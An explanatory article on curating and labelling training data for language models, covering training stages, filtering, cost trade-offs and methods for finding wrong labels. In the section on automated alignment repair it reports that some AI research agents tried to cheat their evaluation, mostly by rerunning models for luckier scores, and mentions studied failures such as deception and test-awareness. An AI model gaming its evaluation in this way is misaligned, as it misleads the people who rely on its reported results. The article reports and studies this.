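# Curating training data to improve the behaviour and performance of AI models

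## What data curation is and where it enters training

Data curation means deciding which examples a machine-learning model trains on, in what form and in what proportion. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns most of what it does from text, so the choice of text strongly affects its knowledge and behaviour. Labelling is the narrower job of attaching a category, score, answer or preference to an example already in the dataset.

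Suppose a company wants to train a customer-support assistant on 30,000 past exchanges. Each is labelled with its topic and whether the answer solved the problem, and an auditor finds every label correct. The dataset is still poor. A third of the answers are near copies because staff pasted from one template, some flatter the customer before getting to the point, and no exchange deals with refunds. A model trained on these exchanges will reproduce the template, flatter customers and guess about refunds. Relabelling cannot fix these faults because the labels are already correct. A curator would thin out the copies, edit or drop the flattering answers, and write or collect some refund cases.

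For decades researchers mostly held the dataset fixed and improved the model. In 2021 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and the founder of Landing AI, campaigned for the reverse, which he called "data-centric AI". In his letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he wrote that "AI systems = Code + Data" and argued that many teams, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, would progress faster by improving the data. The early argument focused on labelling. In one talk Ng described a steel plant where two people labelled defects differently; once they agreed, the plant solved in two days a problem that had lasted months. Three of the five tips in his *The Data Centric AI Approach* concern labels. The argument has since widened beyond labels, because most of the text used to train language models needs none. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, surveys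 alignment methods by how developers construct the data, whereas much earlier work sorted them by mathematical objective.

### How an example changes a model

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that this token becomes slightly more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

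L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token in turn. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is true, kind or useful.

The loss at any position is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 30% of the support answers open with a compliment, a model that fits the data well will open with a compliment about 30% of the time, even if nobody wanted that or noticed the pattern when assembling the dataset. Likewise, ten thousand pasted copies of a template affect the parameters about as much as ten thousand separate answers would.

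### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages, and what counts as a training example differs between stages. Published counts of examples come mainly from "fully open" models, whose makers release the training data along with the finished parameters. As Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, most downloadable models still come with undisclosed or half-documented data, and developers of the leading commercial models disclose less. The table therefore follows *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a detailed account of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The last three rows give the counts for the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step before answering.

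| Stage | One example | Amount in Olmo 3 | What a curator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A document, such as a web page, paper or code file | 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents | Sources, filters, duplicates, the share of each topic |
| Midtraining | A selected document, worked problem or question with its answer | 99.95 billion tokens from 236 million documents | Which skills the text exercises, and how much of it is synthetic |
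| Supervised fine-tuning | A request with the response the model should give | 2,253,916 examples | The requests, and the content and style of the responses |
| Preference training | A request with a better and a worse response | 200,000 pairs | Both responses, and the difference between them |
| Reinforcement learning | A task with a grader | 104,869 tasks | Which tasks, how hard they are, and what the grader accepts |

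A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read, so curators process it with rules and small classifiers. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering and deduplication (the removal of exact and near copies) left 9.7 billion, and about 3.15 billion of those contributed text to the final mix. According to Ai2's *Data Cleaning, Filtering, & Mixing Resources for Foundation Models*, such filtering usually aims for informative text in the desired languages, with little toxicity or personal information.

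Midtraining uses far less text than pretraining, but the choice of text has much more effect per token. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, the average maths score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during this stage, on less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining had used. Some of that gain should be discounted, because the midtraining mix contains practice problems modelled on the training set of one of the maths tests, and Ettinger and colleagues warn that text in the form of tasks has an outsized effect on test results. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It midtrains copies of a single base model on 100 to 500 billion tokens aimed at software engineering, then gives the copies and the original identical fine-tuning. The midtrained copies did better on every benchmark. On one set of programming tasks, fewer of their attempts failed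 because the model ran out of space for text (0.6%, down from 4.1%). Many developers add a stage of training on long documents at about this point, which took 50 or 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, depending on the model.

Supervised fine-tuning turns a system that continues text into one that answers requests. The training calculation is the same as before, but it is usually applied only to the response. Dataset sizes vary by a factor of four even among recent open recipes. Olmo 3 used 2.25 million examples, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports 3,007,676, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports 9.01 million. Other language models wrote most of the Olmo 3 responses, which reproduced some of those models' habits. Ai2 had to filter out responses that named other developers, as well as reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

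Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Ai2 took each better response from a model with 32 billion parameters and each worse one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion, so it didn't need labellers to rank them. The contrast between the responses mattered more than the quality of the better ones. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, further fine-tuning on the better responses alone lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. Text that hurts performance at one stage can therefore be useful at the next, so it is risky to call a dataset good without saying what it is for.

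Reinforcement learning supplies no response to copy. The model writes several attempts at a task and a grader scores them. For a maths problem the grader may be a program that compares the final answer with a reference; for open-ended chat it is often another language model that gives a mark between 0 and 1. In the Olmo 3 version each attempt then receives

A_i = r_i − mean(r),

where r_i is its score and the mean runs over all attempts at that task. If two attempts in eight pass, each pass gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, and training makes the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less so. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every value is zero and the task has no effect. For the 7-billion model Ai2 therefore ran each task eight times in advance and dropped those the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. The grader deserves as much care as the task,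 since an answer that merely looks right to a careless grader gets the same push as a correct one.

### Five operations

A curator can remove an example, correct it, reweight it, rewrite it or add a new one. Olmo 3 offers a case of each.

Removing means taking an example out of the dataset. In a collection of real user conversations, Ai2 removed or reduced the number of requests that were irrelevant to the model, such as requests to generate an image. Correcting means fixing a fault in an example and leaving the rest unchanged. Some worked solutions in a borrowed maths dataset broke off before the answer, so the team regenerated them using the original model with twice the length limit, and discarded any that were still unfinished.

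Reweighting changes how often an example appears. The pool of program code held 137 billion tokens and the final pretraining mix contains 409 billion, so the average piece of code appears about three times. Its share of the text went from roughly 1.5% to 6.9%, while web pages fell from 87% to 76%. (Removal is the limiting case, a weight of zero.)

Rewriting changes how a text is written while keeping its substance. Ai2 had a language model rewrite mathematical web pages into cleaner text, which produced 5.6 billion tokens. A short trial training run that included these tokens raised scores on two maths tests by 18.5 and 27.4 points. Those gains are measured against the model before the trial, so they include any effect the extra training would have had regardless of the text used.

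Curators add data to fill gaps in the training set. To train the model to use software tools, the team generated 200,000 exchanges in which language models wrote the user's requests, the tools' replies and the assistant's responses. The team also made much smaller additions, such as 290 prompts about the model's own identity in a fine-tuning set of more than two million prompts.

### Precision and recall

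Curators of large datasets use automatic filters to find bad examples, but filters flag some good examples and miss some bad ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and recall is the share of bad items that are flagged. If 500 of 10,000 support answers are flattering and a filter flags 400 answers, 300 of them correctly, its precision is 300/400, or 75%, and its recall is 300/500, or 60%. Deleting everything flagged would remove 100 good answers and leave 200 flattering ones. A stricter threshold usually improves one figure and worsens the other.

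High precision is hard to achieve when faults are rare. If 1% of a million documents are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 9,000 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones, a precision of about 15%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how useful the harmless text was for training.

Redefining what a filter should remove sometimes helps more than improving the classifier. Ai2 wanted to keep private information out of a collection of PDFs, but a rule against any document that links a named person to an employer would discard research papers along with bank statements. Ai2 instead used one model to look for personal details and another to identify the type of document, and removed only the types not meant for the public. This removed 4.9% of the collection.

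### Alignment and performance

Performance is how well a model does the tasks people give it. Developers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of marking the results. A score might be the share of competition maths problems the model answers correctly, or the share of its programs that pass their tests.

Alignment means how far a model behaves as its developers and users intend, for example by being honest, not flattering people and declining to help with serious harm. It has no single right answer to check against, so researchers measure it with test sets of risky requests, other language models acting as judges, and people reading transcripts. This evidence can be thin. Ettinger and colleagues report that filtering irrelevant topics out of the fine-tuning data improved the model's behaviour, but they judged this with what they call a "vibe test"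 on a small internal set of questions. They also published a safety score, which is more systematic but covers only part of alignment. Instruction following involves both capability and alignment, since a model that ignores a user's word limit is less capable and less aligned.

Training can improve a model's performance and behaviour together, or improve one while worsening the other. Over the last two stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that answers without step-by-step reasoning went from 8.2 to 57.9 on a hard maths competition, while its safety score fell from 92.1 to 89.5. Both scores rose in the version that reasons step by step.

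Changing only the data produces similarly mixed results. In one series of trials, Ai2 added up to 100,000 examples of one further kind to a base set of 100,000 fine-tuning examples. Adding safety examples raised a general chat score from 19.0 to 33.0 and left maths almost unchanged. Adding examples of precise instructions raised the instruction-following score from 35.7 to 70.4, but one of the two coding scores dropped from 35.4 to 25.0. These were small trials, and the additions enlarged the dataset as well as changing its make-up. The larger size may explain some of the gains but is unlikely to explain the loss in coding.

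## Deciding whether curation is worth the effort

Curating data takes time that could go into better training methods or more careful testing, and money that could buy more compute. Engineers who favour data work argue that it often costs less than extra compute, that behaviours a model learns early persist, that one fault in the data reaches every user, and that regulators and customers want records. Each argument holds in some circumstances, and the cost argument depends heavily on where the text comes from.

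### The price of text

Most pretraining text costs its collectors almost nothing, because they copy it from the public web. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the text instead, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that writers earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, and produce 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think. Even at this rate, about $2.14 per thousand words, writing the text would typically have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train.

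The rate is deliberately low. At this rate, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would be worth $85,560, whereas the publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing. Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers should compensate writers. They also present the opposing arguments that a programmer who learns from a blog post owes its author no share of a later pay rise, and that a duty to pay for text could leave only the richest companies able to train large models.

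The estimate shows which datasets a developer could afford to commission. At the low rate, the pretraining text of Olmo 3 (roughly 4.4 trillion words) would cost about $9.5 billion to write. A fine-tuning set of 2,400 responses, at 300 words each, would cost about $1,500 at the low rate and $576,000 at *Britannica*'s. Developers can therefore commission small datasets for the later stages of training, but they have to select pretraining data from text that already exists. Data work is cheap at that stage largely because nobody pays the writers. It can also be good value. In DataComp-LM, a set of experiments on filtering web text, better filtering substituted for a several-fold increase in compute, although the best filter can change with the size of the training run.

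### A data-only repair of Claude Opus 4.8

A study published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes close to a direct test of what data alone can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. In most experiments the agents could change both the data and the training method, but in one the agent could only create data.

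That experiment began with a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through development that had received some supervised training on alignment but not most of what Anthropic normally adds. The agent, a slightly less capable model called Claude Sonnet 5, assembled a dataset, saw how the checkpoint scored after training on it, and tried again. The scores came from Petri, a tool that uses a language model to stage difficult conversations and grade the replies. Chen and colleagues rejected any dataset that significantly worsened one of the ten behaviours, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice it was being tested.

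In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's audit score and a perfect score. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72% on the same scale. The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. By comparison, Tülu 3, an open recipe, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons.

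Anthropic describes the winning dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but doesn't explain how it calculated this figure. If the figure refers to the number of examples, the production procedure would have used about 36 million, many of which presumably served purposes that the audit doesn't measure.

The 65% probably overstates the dataset's effect somewhat. It is the best result from more than 50 attempts, measured with the same audit that guided the search, so part of it may be due to luck or a close fit to that audit. The experiment shows that a small, well-chosen dataset can produce most of the effect of a much longer alignment process on this measure, but because the training method was fixed, it can't show whether a better method would have done more.

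### When the training method mattered more

Chen and colleagues compared data and method directly by trying to reduce sycophancy in a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B (about 2 billion parameters). They ran the agents' search four times with different restrictions, and scored each solution by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed across several tests. A coarse check excluded solutions that badly damaged the model's general ability.

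| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data, copied unchanged | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data, including the model's own responses | 4.5% |
| The same freedom over data, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any permitted data and any method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation trains a model to match the probabilities that a better-behaved version of itself gives to every possible next token, such as the same model answering without pressure from the user. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes one written response more likely. Adding self-distillation raised the best score fourfold, while freedom over the training data produced no gain. Most of the unrestricted solutions also adjusted the model's internal activity directly, often to produce a less sycophantic version for it to imitate.

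This result seriously challenges the assumption that data is always the first thing to fix, though it covers one behaviour in one small model, with a single run for each row. The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. The total is a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n results), so one very low result pulls it down sharply. The two data-only searches closed 41% and 37% of the gap on a test of how the model gives feedback, but less than 2% on a test built from personal disputes in which the user hopes to hear that they were in the right.

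The rules also prevented the agents from using text written by any stronger model, so in most cases a 2-billion-parameter model had to write its own examples of good behaviour. Ai2, by contrast, had other language models write most of Olmo 3's fine-tuning responses. A developer with better training text might gain more from ordinary fine-tuning than this experiment suggests.

The same study provides little evidence that collecting more examples helps. Chen and colleagues could recover the size of the training set for 1,449 of the solutions their agents proposed for small models. For seven of the ten behaviours, size had almost no relation to the score, with rank correlations between −0.12 and +0.11 (a value of 1 would mean that larger sets always scored higher). The clear exception was power-seeking, where the lowest-scoring tenth of solutions averaged 286 examples and the highest-scoring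 tenth averaged 530. The solutions differed in other ways too, so these figures can't show what would happen if a developer enlarged a dataset and changed nothing else.

A weak relation between dataset size and score is a reason to doubt the value of more data, but it doesn't weaken the case for choosing examples well. *CamelEval* (2024) reports that low-quality data significantly hurt an Arabic model's test results after pretraining, yet its developers still tended to overemphasise quantity because rows and tokens are easy to count.

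### Faults that last and faults that spread

The best argument for cleaning pretraining text early is that some of its effects survive later training. However, 2,400 examples added late in the training of Claude Opus 4.8 removed much of the bad behaviour the audit measured, which weakens that argument. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Until someone tests this, early cleaning is easiest to justify for faults that fine-tuning tends to hide rather than remove, such as dangerous knowledge.

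One argument for curation is that a model's bad habits can reach many people. An employee with a bad habit affects only their own customers, but every copy of a model has the same parameters. If an assistant gives ten million answers a day and a bad habit appears in one of every 10,000, about a thousand people a day will encounter it.

For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Two described problems with data for self-driving cars. In one case, a driving model had picked up a directional bias because its training data contained too much from some regions and too little from others. The other practitioner worked with records of 10,000 crashes. The most severe crashes destroy the recording equipment, so the dataset lacked the tenth of crashes that, by this person's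 account, make up 95% of fatal accidents. Cleaning the data could not recover those cases, so the team would have to get them from somewhere else.

Curating the data isn't always the easiest way to fix a fault, even one that does more harm because the model repeats it. A developer can often suppress a habit by placing an instruction before every conversation or filtering the model's answers. These measures take hours rather than weeks, but they need maintenance and users sometimes find ways around them, so they suit urgent or minor faults better than serious ones.

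### Records for regulators and customers

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is the most specific legal reason to curate training data. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also have practices for collecting the data, preparing it and checking it for bias. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring, but usually not ordinary chatbots or coding assistants.

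These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the change covers the part of the Act that contains Article 10. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

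The delay makes the law a weaker reason to spend money this month. It is less of an excuse for poor records, because a team that discards its records of where its data came from may not be able to reconstruct them two years later. Companies that build a high-risk system on someone else's model also have a reason to ask the supplier for records before the deadline.

Some developers already require their training data to be lawful. A participant in Gopinath and colleagues' study who worked on large language models said that their organisation accepts only lawful content, with permissive licences or explicit contracts. The same person complained that it is impossible to know which data is legal at that scale. Another pointed out that deleting someone's record, as European privacy law can require, doesn't remove its influence on a trained model. Participants from the car industry cared more about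 representative data and well-calibrated sensors than about privacy law. They made up nine of the 16 participants, so the study can't show how common either attitude is.

### What practitioners do

The best-known evidence that neglecting data causes trouble comes from interviews held in mid-2020, before modern chatbots. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI for fields such as medicine and conservation in India, the United States and parts of Africa. They looked for "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes a series of later failures. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one case, developers trained an eye-disease detection system on very clean images, and it failed in clinics when images had specks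 of dust on them.

Companies that sell data services have used this study. Scale AI's *Doing the data work* presents it as an attempt to quantify the effects of bad data. The 92% figure is the share of practitioners who reported such a problem. Sambasivan and colleagues did not compare projects that spent heavily on data with projects that didn't, so a buyer can't use their figures to estimate the return on that spending.

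Later interviews suggest that people who build language model datasets value data quality but don't agree on what it is. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten of them at Google for *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*. All ten said that assessing data quality was a challenge, and all checked it by looking at examples in a spreadsheet. One said, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle." Model developers in the group said they left the training data alone unless the model's output surprised them. The lack of an agreed definition is understandable, since *What Makes a High Quality Training Dataset for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies 18 characteristics of a good dataset.

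Spot checks do not scale, so by 2026 some teams were using models to help find annotation errors. An engineer whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed trains a first model on the annotated data, then looks for sequences where its error is unusually high. The annotations on these sequences are often wrong, and the team corrects them before training again. This method covers far more data than people could read, but the model tends to miss mistakes that the annotators made consistently, because it was trained on the same annotations. Gopinath and colleagues also found that teams could explain their own stage of the work but nobody was responsible for the whole process, so some defects passed through several stages that each looked correct.

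Published model reports don't show whether the largest companies do better. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined three years of documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The reports mostly described how developers used their alignment data in training, but gave few details about how they chose the prompts or filtered the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much these companies spend on curation or what they gain from it.

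### A worked budget

Suppose a team plans to train a model with 7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of web text, and has to choose between a month of cleaning and a longer training run. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the planned run needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations.

If each GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the run takes about 29,000 GPU-hours and costs about $73,000.

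An engineer working 160 hours at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, costs $24,000. Scoring the text and running small trials adds $6,000, bringing the cleaning budget to $30,000. The same money would buy 12,000 more GPU-hours, enough to train on 41% more tokens.

Let C be the cost of the planned run, K the cost of cleaning, and g the gain from cleaning, expressed as the extra raw text it is worth. If g is 0.2, a model trained on a trillion cleaned tokens performs as well as one trained on 1.2 trillion uncleaned tokens. Cleaning is the better purchase when

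g × C > K.

For this team, g has to exceed 0.41. The size of the run matters so much because one engineer costs the same whether the model is small or large. With K held at $30,000, the break-even point moves as follows (for the largest runs, scoring the text would add something to K):

| Cost of the planned run | Gain needed for cleaning to pay |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 300% |
| $73,000 | 41% |
| $300,000 | 10% |
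| $3 million | 1% |

Nobody knows g before trying, and a gain in a small trial may shrink in the full run. If cleaning has only an even chance of helping, the gain when it does help must be at least 82% for cleaning to be worth the effort. Reusing the cleaned text lowers the required gain. If the team trains three models of this size on it, 14% is enough.

The supply of text also matters, because once the team has used all its suitable text, a longer run can only repeat it. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which up to four passes over the same text caused little loss of quality, so the extra compute would still be useful for a while. This finding also supports filtering, since a team that discards three quarters of a trillion-token collection can still do a trillion-token run by making four passes over the rest.

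Replacing the engineer with an AI agent would reduce the cost of labour, but extra compute and checking could offset some of the saving. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour for model access, so 160 hours would cost $640. The break-even gain would then fall from 41% to about 9%, if the agent could do the engineer's job with the same $6,000 of compute. In two of their larger experiments, twelve agents with eight GPUs each searched for a week. At the prices used here, each experiment would cost about $8,000 for the agents and $40,000 for the GPUs. Someone also has to check the agents' work, since 39 of the 1,601 solutions in the small-model experiments involved attempts to cheat, most often by rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

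The formula does not work for faults that more compute cannot fix. Fine-tuning the customer-support assistant on its 30,000 past exchanges might cost a few dollars, so no plausible g would justify a month's salary. But further training on the same exchanges would fix neither the flattery nor the gap on refunds. The team should instead compare the cost of cleaning with the cost of the fault. If the assistant gives 100 wrong answers about refunds a day and each costs the company $10, a month of an engineer's work that fixes them all pays for itself in 24 days. If an instruction written in an afternoon would prevent half of those errors, the engineer's work would save only $500 a day and take 48 days to pay for itself.

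## Inspecting a dataset and finding wrong labels

It makes sense to inspect the whole dataset before looking for individual wrong labels, because a team can otherwise easily spend a month of cleaning on the wrong fault. For a fine-tuning set, this inspection usually takes days rather than weeks.

### A first pass over an unfamiliar dataset

The curator first records where the data came from, its licence, who labelled it and what instructions the labellers had. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024) gives a full example for a dataset of almost six million photographs, meant for training very small models to detect people. The dataset has a completed datasheet, a standard questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed, and Croissant files, which describe its contents in a form that software can read.

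You can often predict a dataset's faults from a record like this. The photographs come from Open Images, where a machine proposed labels and people checked many of them. People rarely added objects that the machine had missed, so missing labels are likely to be common. One licence may not cover the whole dataset. Banbury and colleagues license the labels under Creative Commons, but the photographs came from Flickr users, and according to the datasheet, readers should verify each image's licence themselves.

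The next step is to read a random sample of the data. Random selection matters because files are often sorted by date or source, so the first hundred rows may all come from one place. A sample of 300 is a sensible start. If 1% of the items had a certain fault, the chance that 300 random items would all be free of it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no cases in 300 therefore makes it reasonable to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. For n clean items, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/n, or about 0.3% for 1,000 items. The same arithmetic applies to missing topics. If none of 300 randomly chosen customer-support exchanges mentions a refund, probably less than 1% of the exchanges in the dataset do.

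A sample that contains faults gives only a rough estimate of the dataset's error rate. If 15 of 300 items are faulty, the estimated rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%. Published error rates have the same weakness. Banbury and colleagues found three errors in 500 images from a bird-detection dataset and reported an error rate of 0.6%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%. Checking those images took them about an hour, whereas checking 300 support exchanges at a minute each would take five hours.

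You can learn little about a dataset's smaller parts from a sample of the whole, so it helps to read some items from each category. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, read 1,000 pages from each of the 16 categories in a set of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document-sorting software. They found that one category name often covered several kinds of document. For example, the "resume" category contained biographies of executives and scanned business cards as well as ordinary CVs.

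Counting is quicker than reading and catches different faults. The curator tabulates the length, language and source of every item and compares each with the label. When many items have exactly the same length, a program may have truncated them. If every unsafe prompt in a safety dataset comes from one website, a classifier may learn the website's style instead of what makes a prompt unsafe.

The pages in RVL-CDIP come from files that tobacco companies released during litigation in the United States, and about 92% of them are stamped with an identification code that helps predict the page's category. A classifier that Larson and Leach trained on the codes alone chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. A classifier using only the file names did almost as well. When they removed the codes, a strong model trained on the full pages lost 11 percentage points of accuracy.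 People reading the pages for their content would probably ignore the stamps, but a curator who knew about the litigation would have a reason to check them.

Software can then group the items by similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar items get similar lists. Larson and Leach turned each page into 512 numbers and looked up the ten training pages closest to each test page. A second program then compared the text and printed features of each candidate pair before counting a match. They found that 35.2% of the test pages had a copy or near copy in the training data. Reading a random sample would reveal little of this duplication, because if every one of 30,000 items had exactly one near copy in the set, 300 random items would contain only one or two complete pairs.

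The last step is to read the odd groups, especially those with conflicting labels and very tight ones, which tend to be templates. In RVL-CDIP, 494 pages contain the phrase "image not available", and 375 of them are labelled "advertisement", a problem that opening a few of the pages would have revealed. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels put every such page in the test set under "advertisement".

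### Confident learning

Confident learning, developed by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, is one of the best-known methods for finding wrong labels. It flags an item as possibly mislabelled when a model trained without its label assigns a high probability to another class. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2024) explains the method in detail.

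Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts, 800 labelled safe and 200 labelled unsafe. It splits them into five parts, trains a classifier on four and records the classifier's probabilities for the prompts in the fifth. It does this five times, each time holding out a different part. Every prompt then has out-of-sample probabilities of being safe and unsafe, which come from a classifier that did not train on that prompt.

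The second step sets a threshold for each class:

t_j = the mean probability of class j among the items with label j.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for safe and 0.70 for unsafe. Each class has its own threshold because classifiers are often less confident about the rarer class, and a single threshold of 0.90 might miss most of the unsafe prompts.

The method then counts each prompt under the class whose threshold it reaches, whatever its label. (With more than two classes, an item can reach several thresholds and goes to the most probable class.) A prompt labelled safe to which the classifier gives a 0.75 probability of being unsafe counts as confidently unsafe. One at 0.60 reaches neither threshold, so it stays out of the count. The result is a table known as the confident joint, shown here with an extra column for the prompts left out:

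| Given label | Confidently safe | Confidently unsafe | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (800 prompts) | 680 | 20 | 100 |
| Unsafe (200 prompts) | 10 | 150 | 40 |

To allow for the prompts left out, the method rescales each row to its full size:

20 × 800/700 ≈ 22.9 and 10 × 200/160 = 12.5.

It therefore estimates that about 23 of the prompts labelled safe are unsafe, and about 12.5 of those labelled unsafe are safe. Together, these mislabelled prompts make up 3.5% of the dataset.

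The last step is to choose which prompts to flag. Under a common rule, the software ranks the prompts labelled safe by the probability of unsafe minus the probability of safe, and flags the top 23. It ranks the prompts labelled unsafe by the reverse difference and flags the top 12 or 13.

This calculation makes two doubtful assumptions. Rescaling assumes that the 140 excluded prompts have the same error rate as the rest, but a classifier is often unsure about the same prompts that confused the annotators. The method also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In practice, an annotator is more likely to mislabel a question about picking the lock of one's own front door than an explicit request for help with a burglary.

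### Mistakes that the classifier has learned

Banbury and colleagues tried confident learning on the labels they would use to evaluate models. They checked all 1,672 images it flagged in the test set and found that only 267 had a wrong label. In the validation set, 81 of the 632 flagged images did. They concluded that people would have to check every flagged image, which made the method too laborious for millions of training images.

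A precision of 16% can still reduce the number of images a person has to check to find each error. Banbury and colleagues estimated an error rate of 6.8% in a training set built from the same kind of labels. If the test set had a similar rate, a person checking images at random would find one error in about 15 images, compared with one in six among the flagged images. But the 267 errors found among the flagged images would then be less than a tenth of all the errors in the test set.

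Low recall is the more serious weakness, and the audit of RVL-CDIP measured it. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels against written criteria, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about. By this standard, 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In the test set, 11.8% were wrong or still uncertain. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the test set with 11 different classifiers. Depending on the classifier, 40% to 57% of the flagged pages had wrong or uncertain labels, but only 10.5% to 22.8% of all such pages were flagged.

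Confident learning missed so many errors because they were systematic and the classifiers had learned them as part of the task. Almost a third of the pages labelled "letter" were mislabelled, and most of those that the reviewers could relabel were memos. Confident learning found only 12% of the errors in that category. The most accurate of the 11 classifiers found the smallest share of errors, perhaps because it had learned these errors best. Larson and Leach caught more errors, at similar precision, by flagging every page where the predicted category differed from the label.

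Random labelling errors are easier to find than consistent ones because a classifier has no pattern to learn from them. Much of the research on error detectors uses random errors, since researchers can add them to a dataset and know exactly where they are. Confident learning has done poorly even on these. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared four detectors on 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series, and confident learning ranked last overall. The best was SimiFeat, which compares each label with the labels of similar items. SimiFeat would probably not have worked on RVL-CDIP, where many similar pages share the same wrong label. Jakubik and colleagues improved confident learning by running the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off, which gives a better measure of its uncertainty. They also tested their detectors on artificial errors, so their gains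 may not carry over to a dataset with a faulty labelling convention.

### Language models as error detectors

A general-purpose language model can judge a label without training on the dataset, so it does not pick up the dataset's conventions the way a purpose-built classifier does. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* on four datasets in which each label records whether a text agrees with its source. They gave 640 examples to four language models, using four prompts with each, and averaged the probabilities. Where the models' answer disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either.

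The models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Based on how often the two experts sided with the models, an estimated 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. So 28% to 62% of the disagreements were real label errors, with the lowest share in the dataset that had the fewest errors. Disagreements were more often real errors when the models were confident. When their average probability for a different label exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the original labels were wrong.

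| Detector | Share of flags that were real errors | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning on the Wake Vision test set | 16% | Not measured |
| Confident learning on the RVL-CDIP test set | 40% to 57% | 10.5% to 22.8% |
| Four language models, any disagreement | 28% to 62% | Not measured |
| Four language models, confidence above 95% | More than two-thirds | Not measured |

The rows come from different data, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. Nahum and colleagues also accepted the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so they could not count errors the models missed.

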